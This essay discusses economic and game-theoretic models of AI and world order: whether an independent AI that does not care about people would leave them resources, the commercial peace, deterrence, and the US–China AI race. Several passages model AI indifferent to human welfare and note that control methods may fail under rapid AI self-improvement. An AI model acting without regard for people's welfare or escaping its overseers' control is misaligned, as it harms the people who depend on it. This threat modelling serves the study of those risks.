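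In the model, if AI makes the resources people control ten times as productive, people need only 10% of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI. If AI could produce 80% as much without people, their help is worth 20% of the output, so both sides can gain from a deal that gives people between 10% and 20% of the resources. If several AI systems compete for their help, people can get the full 20%. But if AI learns to produce 95% as much on its own, competition can't raise people's share above 5%, which is less than the 10% they need to be as well off as before. If AI needs no help, their share falls to zero, however many AI systems compete.

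The same result answers an argument from comparative advantage by the economics writer Noah Smith. He argues that people could have well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, because the amount of AI will be limited and its owners will use it where it is most valuable. Similarly, a lawyer who types faster than a typist still hires one, because the lawyer's time is worth more when spent on legal work. Mohseni accepts that people could still add something to production, but replies that their contribution would also need to be worth more than the land, energy and materials it takes to keep them well off.

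Greater wealth makes people cheaper to support, but it doesn't give an uncaring AI any reason to support them. Mohseni therefore asks how much the AI would have to care. When AI is fully independent and has nearly all the bargaining power, people end up better off than before AI only if the weight that it gives to their welfare, between 0 and 1, is more than

*k*/(*k* + 0.37*s*),

where *k* is how much the AI can achieve with a unit of resources and *s* is how productive resources are in human hands compared with before AI. If both are 10, the required weight is 0.73. If *k* rises to 100 and *s* stays at 10, it is 0.96. If *s* also rises to 100, it falls back to 0.73. The numbers depend on the units in which one measures welfare, but the comparison shows what the pessimistic result rests on: AI's uses for resources have to grow faster than people's. Mohseni also grants that an AI with no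 use for what people own might simply leave them alone.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes how natural selection could favour AI that benefits people. Copies of one model share the same software and infrastructure, so a single failure can disable them all. A family of models that uses some of its resources to help people grows less in normal times, but survives more of these failures if people restore the copies that helped them.

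When people offer only this kind of help, the share of copies that selection leads to benefit people is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *a*)/(2*s* − 1),

or zero if that is negative and one if it is above one. Here *p* is the chance of a shared failure in each cycle of training and use, and *c* is the fraction of its resources that a copy gives up to help people. The letter *s* now stands for how accurately people direct their help, from 0.5 for pure guesswork to 1 for perfect judgement, and *a* is how well AI can restore itself compared with how well people can restore it.

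Suppose failures strike in 2% of cycles and helping people takes 4% of an AI copy's resources. If people's judgement is perfect and AI cannot repair itself, half of the copies benefit people. If their judgement is 90% accurate, the share falls to 38%. It reaches zero once AI can restore itself about 31% as well as people can restore it. AI would still need people at that point, but not enough to justify the resources used to help them.

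People may also stop rewarding good behaviour by AI systems. Checking which systems deserve help takes effort, and everyone benefits from the result, so each person would rather leave the checking to others. Even if selection can sustain some good behaviour, it may be too little to prevent the human population from declining. Lo and Zhao do find that dependence offers some protection, because an AI that can't restore itself would be weakened if fewer people could restore it. Their model assumes that AI behaviour passes from one generation of models to the next, and that copies within a family act independently.

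Neither model has elections, and both mostly treat humanity as a single group, but Mohseni also considers what happens when people are divided into several groups. If AI needs something that several identical groups can supply, those groups undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have got without a deal. Only people who control something that AI can't get elsewhere, such as advanced chips, keep their bargaining power. In his example, a small group that controls such a supply remains better off than it was before AI until AI is almost fully independent. Everyone else comes to depend on the AI's goodwill much earlier. If AI remains a tool, they depend on the goodwill of the people who control it.

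## Trade, economic rivalry and peace

A ruler has a reason to treat people well while he needs them, and the commercial peace thesis extends this idea to foreigners. A government that needs another country's goods, customers or capital should be slower to attack it. Montesquieu and Kant argued for this without statistics. Political scientists and economists have since tested it on more than a century of data. They have mostly measured trade, from which both sides gain. Rivalry for markets and technology may affect peace differently, as Lenin argued.

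### Four ways in which markets might prevent war

The cost-of-war argument depends on how much trade a war destroys. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, estimated that military conflicts between 1950 and 2000 cut trade between the two countries involved by more than 35%, and that this trade took about 17 years to return to normal. Their trade with other countries hardly changed. The loss is rarely total, though. Russia kept sending gas to Europe through Ukrainian pipelines, and paying Ukraine for transit, for almost three years after its full-scale invasion in 2022.

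Exporters, shipowners and banks with foreign loans may lobby against a war that would disrupt trade, and they have money and access to ministers. But other businesses gain from tension, including arms makers and firms that want to be rid of a foreign competitor, so the effect depends on which businesses the government listens to.

Conquest may also be less profitable than it used to be. An invader can keep a captured mine or wheat field working with forced labour, but an advanced chip factory in Taiwan would still need its engineers, as well as spare parts that foreign companies would probably refuse to sell. The political scientist Stephen Brooks made this argument about multinational production in *Producing Security* (2005). The main evidence against it comes from Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), which showed that Nazi Germany extracted a great deal from the industrial economies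 of western Europe. An invader may also be satisfied with depriving a rival of the factory, even if he can't run it himself.

Finally, markets can help governments show that their threats are serious. If a minister threatens a neighbour and investors respond by selling the country's bonds, the threat has already cost the country money. A bluffing government would be less willing to accept that loss, so the neighbour has reason to believe a minister who repeats the threat. This mechanism, which Eric Gartzke, Quan Li and Charles Boehmer proposed in 2001, works only if investors are free to move their money out of the country.

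### Bargains that both sides prefer to war

If war is costly, why don't the two sides agree beforehand on roughly what the war would decide, and save the cost? Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, built a simple model around this question. Two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1 in total, such as a territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and the war costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. A can therefore expect *p* − *a* from war, and B can expect 1 − *p* − *b*. Both prefer peace if A's share is

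between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*.

If sides A and B have an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 0.1 from the fighting whoever wins, any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than war. If war would also destroy trade worth 0.15 to each, their losses rise to 0.25 each and the range widens to between 0.25 and 0.75.

It is tempting to conclude that trade makes war less likely because there are now more deals to choose from. But acceptable deals existed before the trade did. If the two states would have fought anyway, something other than a shortage of deals must have stopped them from agreeing, and more deals will help only if they weaken that obstacle. Fearon thought there were two main obstacles, private information and promises that a state would later have a reason to break. (A third is that some prizes, such as a throne, are hard to divide. He found this less convincing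 because governments can usually compensate each other, as when the United States bought Alaska.)

Private information matters because a government knows more than its rival about its own army and how much its people will endure. Suppose A makes one demand, and B must accept it or go to war. B may be resolute, with a war cost of 0.1, or reluctant, with a war cost of 0.3, and A doesn't know which. A can demand 0.6, which B will accept either way, or risk demanding 0.8, which B will accept only if it is reluctant. With the trade described above, both demands rise by 0.15 because B has more to lose from war. The table gives A's expected payoff.

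| A's estimate that B is reluctant | Trade | Safe demand | Risky demand | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 0.60 | 0.64 | Risky |
| 60% | Yes | 0.75 | 0.67 | Safe |
| 80% | No | 0.60 | 0.72 | Risky |
| 80% | Yes | 0.75 | 0.81 | Risky |

Trade prevents the war if A is 60% sure that B is reluctant to fight, because the gamble now puts A's own trade at risk. If A is 80% sure, it gambles with or without trade, and there is a 20% chance of war. A resolute B can't prevent this by saying it is resolute, since a reluctant B would say the same to get better terms. A costly signal, such as a threat that frightens investors, can help when trade alone can't.

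In the example, trade also makes A greedier. Schneider and Barbieri (1999) noted in *Globalization and Peace* that the newest formal models of the time predicted that trade would have a negligible effect on conflict, and that one important model predicted it would make conflict worse. Economists who assumed that trade always promotes peace had counted the losses from war but had not considered how each side would use the other's fear of them.

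The problem of broken promises arises when one state is declining. Suppose the prize is worth 1 in each of two years, and a war now would settle both years. A would win with probability 0.8 this year but only 0.2 next year, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. A can expect 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5 from fighting now. To prevent war, B could let A have the whole prize this year and promise it a large share next year. But next year B will be strong enough to offer only 0.1, and A will have to accept. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1 to A, which is less than 1.5, so A attacks.

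If war would also destroy trade worth 0.15 a year to A, attacking is worth 1.2. Peace is now worth only 1, because next year A will be too weak and too dependent on trade to insist on any share. A still attacks, even though the lost trade is worth more than the losses from fighting, and only a larger loss would stop it.

### Two centuries of trade and conflict

John Oneal and Bruce Russett produced the best-known evidence for the commercial peace. In *Causes of Peace*, Oneal and Russett (2001) used data on nearly 10,000 pairs of states from 1885 to 1992 to study militarised disputes, which range from a threat of force to full-scale war. They measured how much each country depended on another by the trade between them relative to national income. They estimated that a pair was 43% less likely than a typical pair to have a dispute in a given year if both states depended on their trade with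 each other, so a yearly risk of 3% would fall to 1.7%. A higher level of democracy in the less democratic state reduced the risk by 33%, and membership of many of the same international organisations reduced it by 24%. All three together reduced it by 71%.

Peace also encourages trade, since few merchants invest in a country that their own may soon fight. Oneal and Russett therefore tested whether past trade between two countries helped predict disputes after accounting for their earlier disputes. It did, especially for disputes in which soldiers died. Researchers led by Nathaniel Beck had controlled for the number of years since the two countries' last dispute and found that the benefit of trade disappeared. Oneal and Russett object that trade may have caused those peaceful years, in which case controlling for them removes part of the effect being tested. The objection is fair, but the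 peaceful years may also reflect long-standing good relations that encouraged the trade. Checking whether trade or peace came first can't fully separate these explanations.

Katherine Barbieri's *Economic Interdependence* (1996) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. She examined the years from 1870 to 1938, with 270 militarised disputes and 14 wars, and found that heavy trade between two countries made disputes more likely but had little effect on whether they went to war. Her data stop before the long peace among the rich trading countries after 1945. Including that period could overstate how much trade promotes peace, because American protection also kept those countries at peace.

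The choice of measure explains part of the disagreement. Barbieri measured a partner's importance by its share of a country's total trade. Suppose two countries each have an income of 1,000. The first trades 100 in all, 50 of it with its neighbour. The second trades 800, 80 of it with its neighbour. Barbieri's measure is 50% for the first and 10% for the second. But in a war with its neighbour, the first would lose trade worth 5% of its income, and the second would lose 8%. Trade as a percentage of income is therefore the better measure for the cost-of-war argument. Martin and colleagues add that Barbieri did not control for distance. Neighbours trade more and also quarrel more, so without that control trade can seem to cause the quarrels.

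Martin and his colleagues asked why a huge expansion of world trade had not brought a matching fall in conflict. In their model, as in Fearon's, states fight because they have private information. Trade between two countries increases what they would lose by fighting each other, but trade with everyone else reduces it, because each has other suppliers and customers to fall back on. Globalisation should then make local wars more likely but a world war less likely, since a world war would cut off all of a country's trading partners at once.

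They tested this on conflicts from 1950 to 2000, counting shows of force, uses of force and wars. For countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, they calculated how the average yearly risk of conflict in 2000 would have differed if trade had stayed at its 1970 level.

| Trade between the two countries | Their trade with everyone else | Risk of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 level | 2000 level | 4.46% |
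| 1970 level | 2000 level | 4.81% |
| 2000 level | 1970 level | 3.41% |
| 1970 level | 1970 level | 3.67% |

Thirty years of globalisation thus raised the risk between near neighbours by about a fifth. The effect was small for countries more than 1,000 kilometres apart and tiny beyond 2,000, which the researchers explain by the fact that distant countries have fewer borders and minorities to dispute. (That is little comfort in the case of the United States and China, which are far apart but have a dispute over Taiwan.)

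To check that conflict was not driving the trade figures, Martin and his colleagues used trade from four years earlier, compared each pair of countries with itself over time, and looked at changes in trade that had little to do with the pair's own relations. One such change came when European governments lowered their tariffs for poor countries, which then traded more with the rest of the world. In nearly all of these tests, a pair's trade with other countries raised its risk of conflict. Trade between the two countries reduced the risk less consistently, and the effect disappeared in some comparisons of a pair with itself. They blame poor trade data for countries in conflict. This is plausible, but the evidence that trade between two countries reduces conflict is still weaker than the evidence that trade with others raises it.

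### Free markets or free elections

Gartzke argued in *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) that markets rather than democracy explain why democracies rarely fight each other. Most democracies also have developed economies, open financial markets and similar foreign policies. When he controlled for these, democracy no longer seemed to reduce conflict. He measured financial openness by how few restrictions governments placed on moving money abroad.

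In *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace*, Dafoe (2011) traced Gartzke's result to three choices in the analysis. His sample left out certain communist countries and all years before 1966, he controlled for region, and he mishandled the effects of time. Dafoe concluded that the peace between democracies remained one of the most robust patterns in international relations.

A later study, *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, tested how strong a rival explanation for peace between democracies would have to be. If other pairs of states fight four times as often as pairs of democracies, a hidden factor can explain the whole difference only if it is at least four times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs. Of the factors the study checked decade by decade, only financial openness in the 1980s met the conditions, and only in one of the versions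 tested.

These criticisms defend the democratic peace without refuting the commercial peace, since democracy and markets could both reduce conflict. They do undermine the stronger claim that open markets are enough to secure peace without elections. It is hard to tell whether markets or democracy matters more, because rich countries tend to have both and there have been few wars between them.

### Norman Angell and the war of 1914

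In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the English journalist Norman Angell argued that a war between industrial countries could not make the winner richer. Wealth had come to depend on credit and contracts, so a German army that looted the Bank of England would ruin German banks and merchants who had money in London. He argued that a country also gained nothing by annexing a province, since the inhabitants would still own their farms and factories. The illusion of the title was the belief that conquest made a country richer. Angell thought war was a real danger because so many statesmen held this belief, and he wrote the book to change their minds. He is wrongly remembered for having predicted that such a war could not happen.

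Britain and Germany seemed to illustrate his point. In 1913 Britain bought about 14% of Germany's exports, more than any other country, and Germany was Britain's second-largest customer after India. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London insured much of the German merchant fleet, and Lloyd's told a government committee before the war that the underwriters would have to pay for German ships that the Royal Navy sank. The two countries were also rivals. British newspapers had complained since the 1890s about cheap goods "made in Germany", and by 1913 Germany produced more than twice as much steel as Britain. Yet the pressure for war did not come from businessmen. In the last days of July 1914, leading London bankers begged the government to stay out.

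Critics of the commercial peace treat the First World War as sufficient evidence against it, because countries with a great deal to lose by fighting fought anyway and the lobby for peace failed. In defence of the theory, Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu pointed out in 2012 that the war began among Austria-Hungary, Serbia and Russia, which depended on each other much less than Britain and Germany did, and then spread through alliances. The more interdependent powers had settled earlier crises, such as those over Morocco, without fighting. Patrick McDonald and Kevin Sweeney argued in 2007 that the period was a poor test of free markets, because many governments had raised their tariffs even as steamships and railways increased trade.

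The first of these replies explains where the war started, but not why Germany backed Austria-Hungary at the risk of fighting its best customer. Fearon's problem of broken promises explains that better. Russia was enlarging its army and building railways towards its western border, and German generals feared that by about 1917 they would no longer be able to win. Russia could not credibly promise to leave its future strength unused. McDonald adds that the tsar's government owned most of the railways, whose income helped it to rearm without asking parliament for new taxes. The rulers who took the decisive steps in Vienna, Berlin and St Petersburg were also barely accountable to merchants, so the prospect of merchants losing trade gave those rulers little reason to hold back.

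Angell was right about what the First World War would cost, and the winners ended it in debt. But he hoped people would act on the calculation once they understood it. Even a ruler who believes Angell may attack if he expects to lose a later war, because attacking now may seem the smaller loss.

### Lenin's war and Kautsky's cartel

In *Imperialism, the Highest Stage of Capitalism*, written in Zurich in 1916, Lenin argued that economic competition had caused the First World War. He denied that the war was a mistake by men who had misunderstood their economic interests.

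1. Competition between firms ends in monopoly, as the strongest absorb the rest and join with the banks.
2. These monopolies earn more than they can profitably invest at home, so they export capital and want their governments to secure territory, markets and raw materials for it.
3. By about 1900 the great powers had divided up the whole world, so one could expand only at another's expense.
4. Capitalist countries grow at different speeds. A division that matched their strength in 1880 no longer matches it in 1914, and only force can change it.

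Karl Kautsky, the leading theorist of the German socialists, published a more peaceful prediction in September 1914, just after the First World War had begun. He reasoned that capitalists had learned to replace ruinous competition with cartels, and that their governments could do the same by giving up the arms race and exploiting the rest of the world together. He called this ultra-imperialism. Lenin replied that such an alliance could only be a truce, because its members would keep growing at different speeds and the strongest would demand a larger share.

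This last point, which is close to Fearon's problem of broken promises, is the part of Lenin's theory that has held up best. The second premise has held up less well. British investors put most of their foreign capital into places such as the United States, Argentina, Canada and Australia, and very little into the African territories that Britain had just conquered. Germany's colonies attracted even less. The two empires whose quarrel began the war, Austria-Hungary and Russia, were among the least advanced capitalist powers and imported capital.

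Kautsky's prediction looks more accurate than Lenin's for the period after 1945. Japan and West Germany grew much faster than the United States for decades and took markets from its carmakers and steelworks, but none of the three prepared for war with another. Lenin's defenders can answer that America protected the other two and that all three feared the Soviet Union. They may be right, but their argument implies that competition between capitalist countries doesn't always lead to war. It also implies that the peace depended on a protector, which traders can't provide for themselves.

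Kautsky didn't think his cartel of great powers would benefit everyone. Like a cartel of firms, it would let rivals escape a costly contest at the expense of outsiders, in this case the people of the colonies. The great powers could be at peace with each other while jointly ruling everyone else.

### Trade that a government expects to lose

In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), Dale Copeland argued that dependence on trade can restrain a government or drive it to war, according to the trade its leaders expect in the future. A dependent state has strong reason to keep the peace if it expects trade to continue, but it may prefer to fight while it still can if it expects its supplies to stop.

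In the two-year example, expectations about future trade can decide whether A attacks. If war would now destroy trade worth 0.3 to A in each year, twice as much as before, attacking is worth 1.6 − 0.1 − 0.6 = 0.9 to A and peace is worth 1, so A keeps the peace. But if A learns that B will end the trade next year whatever happens, an attack destroys only this year's trade. Attacking is then worth 1.2 and peace 1.1, so A attacks, although trade this year is as large as before.

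Copeland's theory fits Japan in 1941 very well. Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. In July, the US government froze Japanese assets, which stopped the sales, and Britain and the Dutch government in exile joined in. The Japanese navy had oil for perhaps two years. In December, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. Trade data from 1940 alone would have shown a dependent country with a great deal to lose.

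But Roosevelt froze Japan's assets because it had moved troops into southern Indochina, after four years of war in China. Japan's aggression had thus helped to produce the bleak expectations that are supposed to explain it. Expectations are also hard to measure. Copeland used government archives to study about 40 episodes since 1790, but a historian who knows that a war followed can usually find a minister who was pessimistic about trade. Still, his work suggests that a government can restrain a rival through trade only if the rival believes the trade will last if it behaves well.

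### Dependence as a weapon

Dependence restrains both sides only if both would suffer from a break in trade. The side that can more easily do without the other can threaten to stop selling. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, describes a modern version of this threat, which arises because many global networks run through a few hubs. Most banks, for example, send international payment instructions through SWIFT, a Belgian messaging company. A government with legal power over a hub can watch the traffic for information about its enemies or shut others out of the network, as the United States and the European Union did to Iranian banks in 2012.

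Dependence on trade complicates the argument that trade prevents war by making it more costly, because governments can use that dependence to coerce other countries. A firm chooses the cheapest or best supplier without considering that it is giving the supplier's government leverage over its own country. Millions of such choices can create a dependence that nobody intended, and the countries that gain most from specialising become the easiest to coerce.

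The United States and China now restrict each other's access to chips and rare earths. American firms design the leading AI chips and supply essential tools for making them, and one Dutch company makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them. In October 2022 Washington restricted the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and it persuaded the Dutch and Japanese governments to add their own restrictions. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for cars, missiles and wind turbines. In April 2025, during a tariff war, China began requiring export licences for seven of them. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week in May because it lacked magnets. In October 2025 China announced much broader controls. Three weeks later the two presidents agreed on a truce under which China suspended the broader controls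 for a year and the United States suspended a new restriction of its own.

One can read the truce as a small success for interdependence, since each government found that the other could hurt it, and both stepped back. But both are also trying to depend less on each other. The American defence department bought a stake in a rare-earth mining company in July 2025 and guaranteed it a minimum price, and China is spending heavily to make its own chips. If both succeed, each will have less to lose from a break. Until then, each has good reason to expect less trade, which is the condition Copeland considers dangerous.

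Recent work by economists supports this worry. *The Fragmentation Paradox* (Thierry Mayer, Isabelle Mejean and Mathias Thoenig, 2025) examines policies that reduce a country's dependence on a potential enemy. Such policies limit the damage from a war, but they also weaken the incentive to avoid one. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger, 2025) finds that each country can protect itself by relying less on a dominant power, but that when many do so without coordinating, they break up world trade more than is good for them. This is an externality between states, because each country considers its own security and ignores the harm its withdrawal does to the others.

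A government may still have reason to restrict some sales to a rival. The same chip can be used to train a commercial chatbot or to help design a weapon, and in Fearon's model a sale that shifts future military strength can create a reason for war, even though the prospect of losing trade discourages it. A government that sells ordinary goods freely and restricts only a short, stable list of military ones would preserve most of the trade that a war would put at risk. But the list is hard to keep short when the most valuable commercial technology is also the most useful to an army.

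### Whether AGI would leave anything to trade

In January 2026, a short essay on AGI and world order extended the argument about dependence on the people to dependence between countries. According to the essay, powerful states support common rules and safe shipping because they gain from trade, which they do because each country has a comparative advantage in something. AGI could make the leading countries so much more productive that they no longer needed the others. They would then lose interest in common rules and deal with weaker countries one at a time, on whatever terms they could get.

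The textbook objection is that a country can have a comparative advantage without being better at anything, because the advantage depends on what each country gives up. A lawyer may likewise hire a typist even though the lawyer types faster. Suppose a leading country and a weaker one can each make medicine or bicycles, and each has 1,000 days of work by people or machines.

| | Crates of medicine per day | Bicycles per day | Medicine given up per bicycle |
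|---|---|---|---|
| Leading country | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Weaker country | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

The leading country is better at making both bicycles and medicine, but both countries gain if the weaker one trades it 2,000 bicycles for 2,000 crates of medicine. To make those bicycles itself, the leader would have to give up 4,000 crates of medicine, so it is 2,000 crates better off. The weaker country spends 500 days making the bicycles. In that time it could have made only 1,000 crates of medicine, so it gains 1,000.

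Suppose AGI makes the leader ten times as productive in both industries. The leader still gives up two crates for each bicycle it makes, so its comparative advantage is unchanged and the same trade still benefits both countries. The January argument is therefore wrong if it means that AGI would end comparative advantage simply by making one country better at everything.

But the cost-of-war argument holds only if the gains from trade are large enough to restrain both countries. The leader's gain of 2,000 crates was 2% of the 100,000 it could make before AGI, but is only 0.2% of the million it can make afterwards. For the weaker country, the same trade is still worth half of all the medicine it could make. Comparative advantage still makes trade worthwhile for both, but the leader could break it off and hardly notice, while its partner would suffer badly. In Fearon's terms, the bargaining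 range has widened almost entirely on one side, so the leader can demand more and has little reason to restrain itself.

The gain from trade could also vanish. The two countries in the example gain because they give up different amounts of medicine to make a bicycle. Some of today's differences come from skills that people took generations to acquire, and those differences would shrink if the same AI and robots could do every job everywhere. The gains might then be too small to cover the cost of shipping. But people in a much richer leading country might want more variety and buy things because they are foreign, as people already do with wine and holidays.

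Some countries would keep a strong position because they control something scarce. The essay suggests that the European Union, for instance, could stay relevant by controlling bottlenecks in the technology supply chain and setting standards. Dutch chipmaking machines are one such bottleneck for now, but making them depends on the knowledge of engineers and suppliers, which a capable enough AI might reproduce. Copper, lithium and land for power stations are harder to replace. They are also much easier to seize than an engineer's knowledge, so a country that relies on selling them to an AGI power would also give that power a reason to take its territory.

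## Balance of power, arms races and the AI race between states

If AGI let the leading states do without most of their trade, they would have less to lose by fighting. Other countries would then depend more on deterrence, where a balance of power keeps the peace because any attacker expects to lose more than it gains.

### How a balance makes states safer

In his essay *Of the Balance of Power* (1752), David Hume wrote that Greek cities often joined the weaker side in a war so that no single city could dominate the rest. He wanted Britain to resist France for the same reason, but he thought it had gone too far. He blamed more than half of Britain's wars with France, and all of its public debt, mainly on Britain's own "imprudent vehemence".

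The political scientist Kenneth Waltz turned the idea of a balance of power into a general theory in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). States have no government above them to call on for help, so when one grows stronger, the others arm or form alliances. A balance therefore tends to form even if no state aims for one. Waltz thought two great powers were safer than several, because each can watch the other closely and neither depends on allies who might desert it or drag it into a war.

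A balance of power protects the great powers better than anyone else. Russia, Prussia and Austria preserved the balance among themselves when they partitioned Poland, because each took a share.

Competition can also fail to keep the peace between great powers, because a state that arms for its own safety may frighten its neighbours. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis explained that this dilemma is most dangerous when attack is easier than defence and states cannot tell each other's offensive weapons from defensive ones.

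| | States can tell the weapons apart | States cannot tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence is easier** | Very safe, because a state can protect itself without alarming anyone | States alarm each other, but all of them can still be fairly safe |
| **Attack is easier** | A peaceful state can show its intentions, but an aggressor has the advantage | Most dangerous, because everyone has to arm and may gain by striking first |

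AI models that find flaws in software can be used for both defence and attack. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that Mozilla, using the company's Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026 than in all of 2025. An attacker could use the same model to find and exploit the same flaws. One Chinese analyst wrote in response to Mythos that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. Nobody yet knows whether such models will help attackers or defenders more.

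### What the Cold War shows

The United States and the Soviet Union armed against each other for more than forty years without going to war, although Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones over Korea. American and Chinese armies also fought there, before China had nuclear weapons. Each superpower could destroy the other even after a surprise attack. In 1972 they agreed to limit their missile defences, so that each would stay vulnerable and neither would be tempted to strike first.

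The peace nearly failed several times. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine under American depth charges reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1979 somebody loaded a training tape into an American warning computer, which showed a massive Soviet attack. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false.

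Forty-two years passed between the first Soviet nuclear test and the end of the Soviet Union. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one throughout that period would have been 66%, and at 2% a year it would still have been 43%. The absence of nuclear war is therefore compatible with a risk that few people would knowingly accept. The political scientist John Mueller has also argued that the memory of the Second World War would have kept the peace without nuclear weapons.

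Meanwhile the superpowers fought wars in other countries or armed the two sides. Several million people died in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, most of them citizens of neither superpower. On this record, a balance of power can prevent war between the strongest states, but only with a lot of luck, and it protects everyone else much less.

### The case for winning the race

People who want the United States to win an AI race usually argue as follows.

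1. Advanced AI may give the first state that controls it a decisive advantage.
2. An authoritarian state would abuse that advantage.
3. If democracies held back, authoritarian states would not do the same.
4. Democracies must therefore stay ahead.

Dario Amodei has made this case since 2024, when he proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the year the Soviet Union collapsed. In January 2025 he and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, called for strong export controls in The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025). A year later he wrote that China was the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI, and that AI-enabled authoritarianism terrified him, according to Axios' *Behind the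 Curtain* (2026). *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a critical article, reports that he fears a worldwide dictatorship that can see everything anyone does or says.

To support the second premise, his company, Anthropic, points to Xinjiang, where security agencies under the Chinese Communist Party already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of people's communications. Anthropic argues that the need for human enforcers has always limited dictators, and that AI could remove this limit. It wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. To do so, their governments would stop chip smuggling, close off Chinese companies' access to foreign data centres and act against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's better one.

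The Trump administration also wants the United States to win the AI race, though it talks less about democracy. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

A decisive advantage in AI would end the balance of power. Supporters of deterrence think states are safe when none can dominate the rest, whereas supporters of racing think safety depends on democracies being able to dominate. If the United States gained that advantage, China would have to trust it with a power that the United States refuses to trust China with.

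Not everyone who wants to lead wants to win for good. Anthropic itself objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won permanently. A lead of a year or two could also give the leader time to be cautious, about as much extra time as Amodei said in September would greatly reduce the danger. But to use that time, the leader would have to slow down and give up its lead, and a government that believes the first premise will be reluctant to do that.

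### Whether a lead would be decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that being first would be enough for a state to dominate its rivals. Suppose AI develops through 30 levels of capability. A state at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Dominance would then depend on the size of the lead, and several things tend to keep leads small.

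A laggard can train its models on the leader's outputs or steal the leader's model. AI companies generally reach only level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, and at least level four is needed against well-resourced states. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which a state still has to manufacture. A state with nuclear missiles could deter a much more capable enemy unless AI helped that enemy find and destroy all the missiles.

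Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief from 2021 to 2023, has argued that AI power is likely to remain bipolar, with the United States and China each too capable for the other to shut out. If he is right, neither can end the balance of power by developing AI faster, and each needs to plan for a rival with powerful AI.

The nearest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 to 1949 and ended sooner than it would have because spies had passed bomb designs to Moscow. In that time, the United States could not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe. However, the United States had only a few dozen bombs for most of those years, while a leader in AI could make as many copies of its best model as its computers could run.

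Advocates of racing reply that even a short lead could become decisive once AI speeds up AI research. They think the losers could never catch up, because the winner would use its advantage to stop them, whereas a state that races unnecessarily can slow down later. Anthropic makes a milder version of this claim, arguing that more computing power leads to better algorithms and so to a durable lead.

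If the premise is true, this is a good reason not to fall far behind, but a weaker reason to hurry, because nuclear war and loss of control over AI can't be reversed either. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, could give one state a decisive advantage only if that state's AI improved extremely fast, since rivals would otherwise keep up. But methods for controlling AI are most likely to fail when it improves that fast, and a state that lost control of such a system would face something stronger than its own army.

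Racing also leaves less time to learn how to control each generation of AI. If it doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study each model before a more capable one replaces it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that better models can help with this research. But more computing power can't make treaty negotiations or parliamentary debates go ten times faster.

### Whether restraint would be returned

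The third premise is that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Critics of racing also model the race as a game, but they think the payoffs are different. The table shows what one state gets in each case.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 10 |
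| It races and the other holds back | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back and the other races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Katzke and Futerman call their version a trust dilemma. Each state would rather hold back if the other does, but will race if it expects the other to race. With their numbers, a state does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Even inspections that are far from perfect could then keep both sides from racing.

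The other critique weakens the case for racing less than it seems to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy on their numbers, because a state that races alone gains nothing over one that holds back along with its rival. But racing is still never worse in their table, and it is better if the rival races, so a government with any doubt that its rival would hold back would have reason to race. They argue that cooperation brings further benefits, such as joint safety research. If these raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, a state would hold back when it thought its rival was at least 50% likely to do so. They warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, but the amount of trust that two states need depends on the exact numbers, which nobody has measured.

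Those who favour an AI race have one strong historical example. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, and in 1972 the two superpowers signed a treaty that banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. But the United States lost little by keeping to the treaty, because it could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons.

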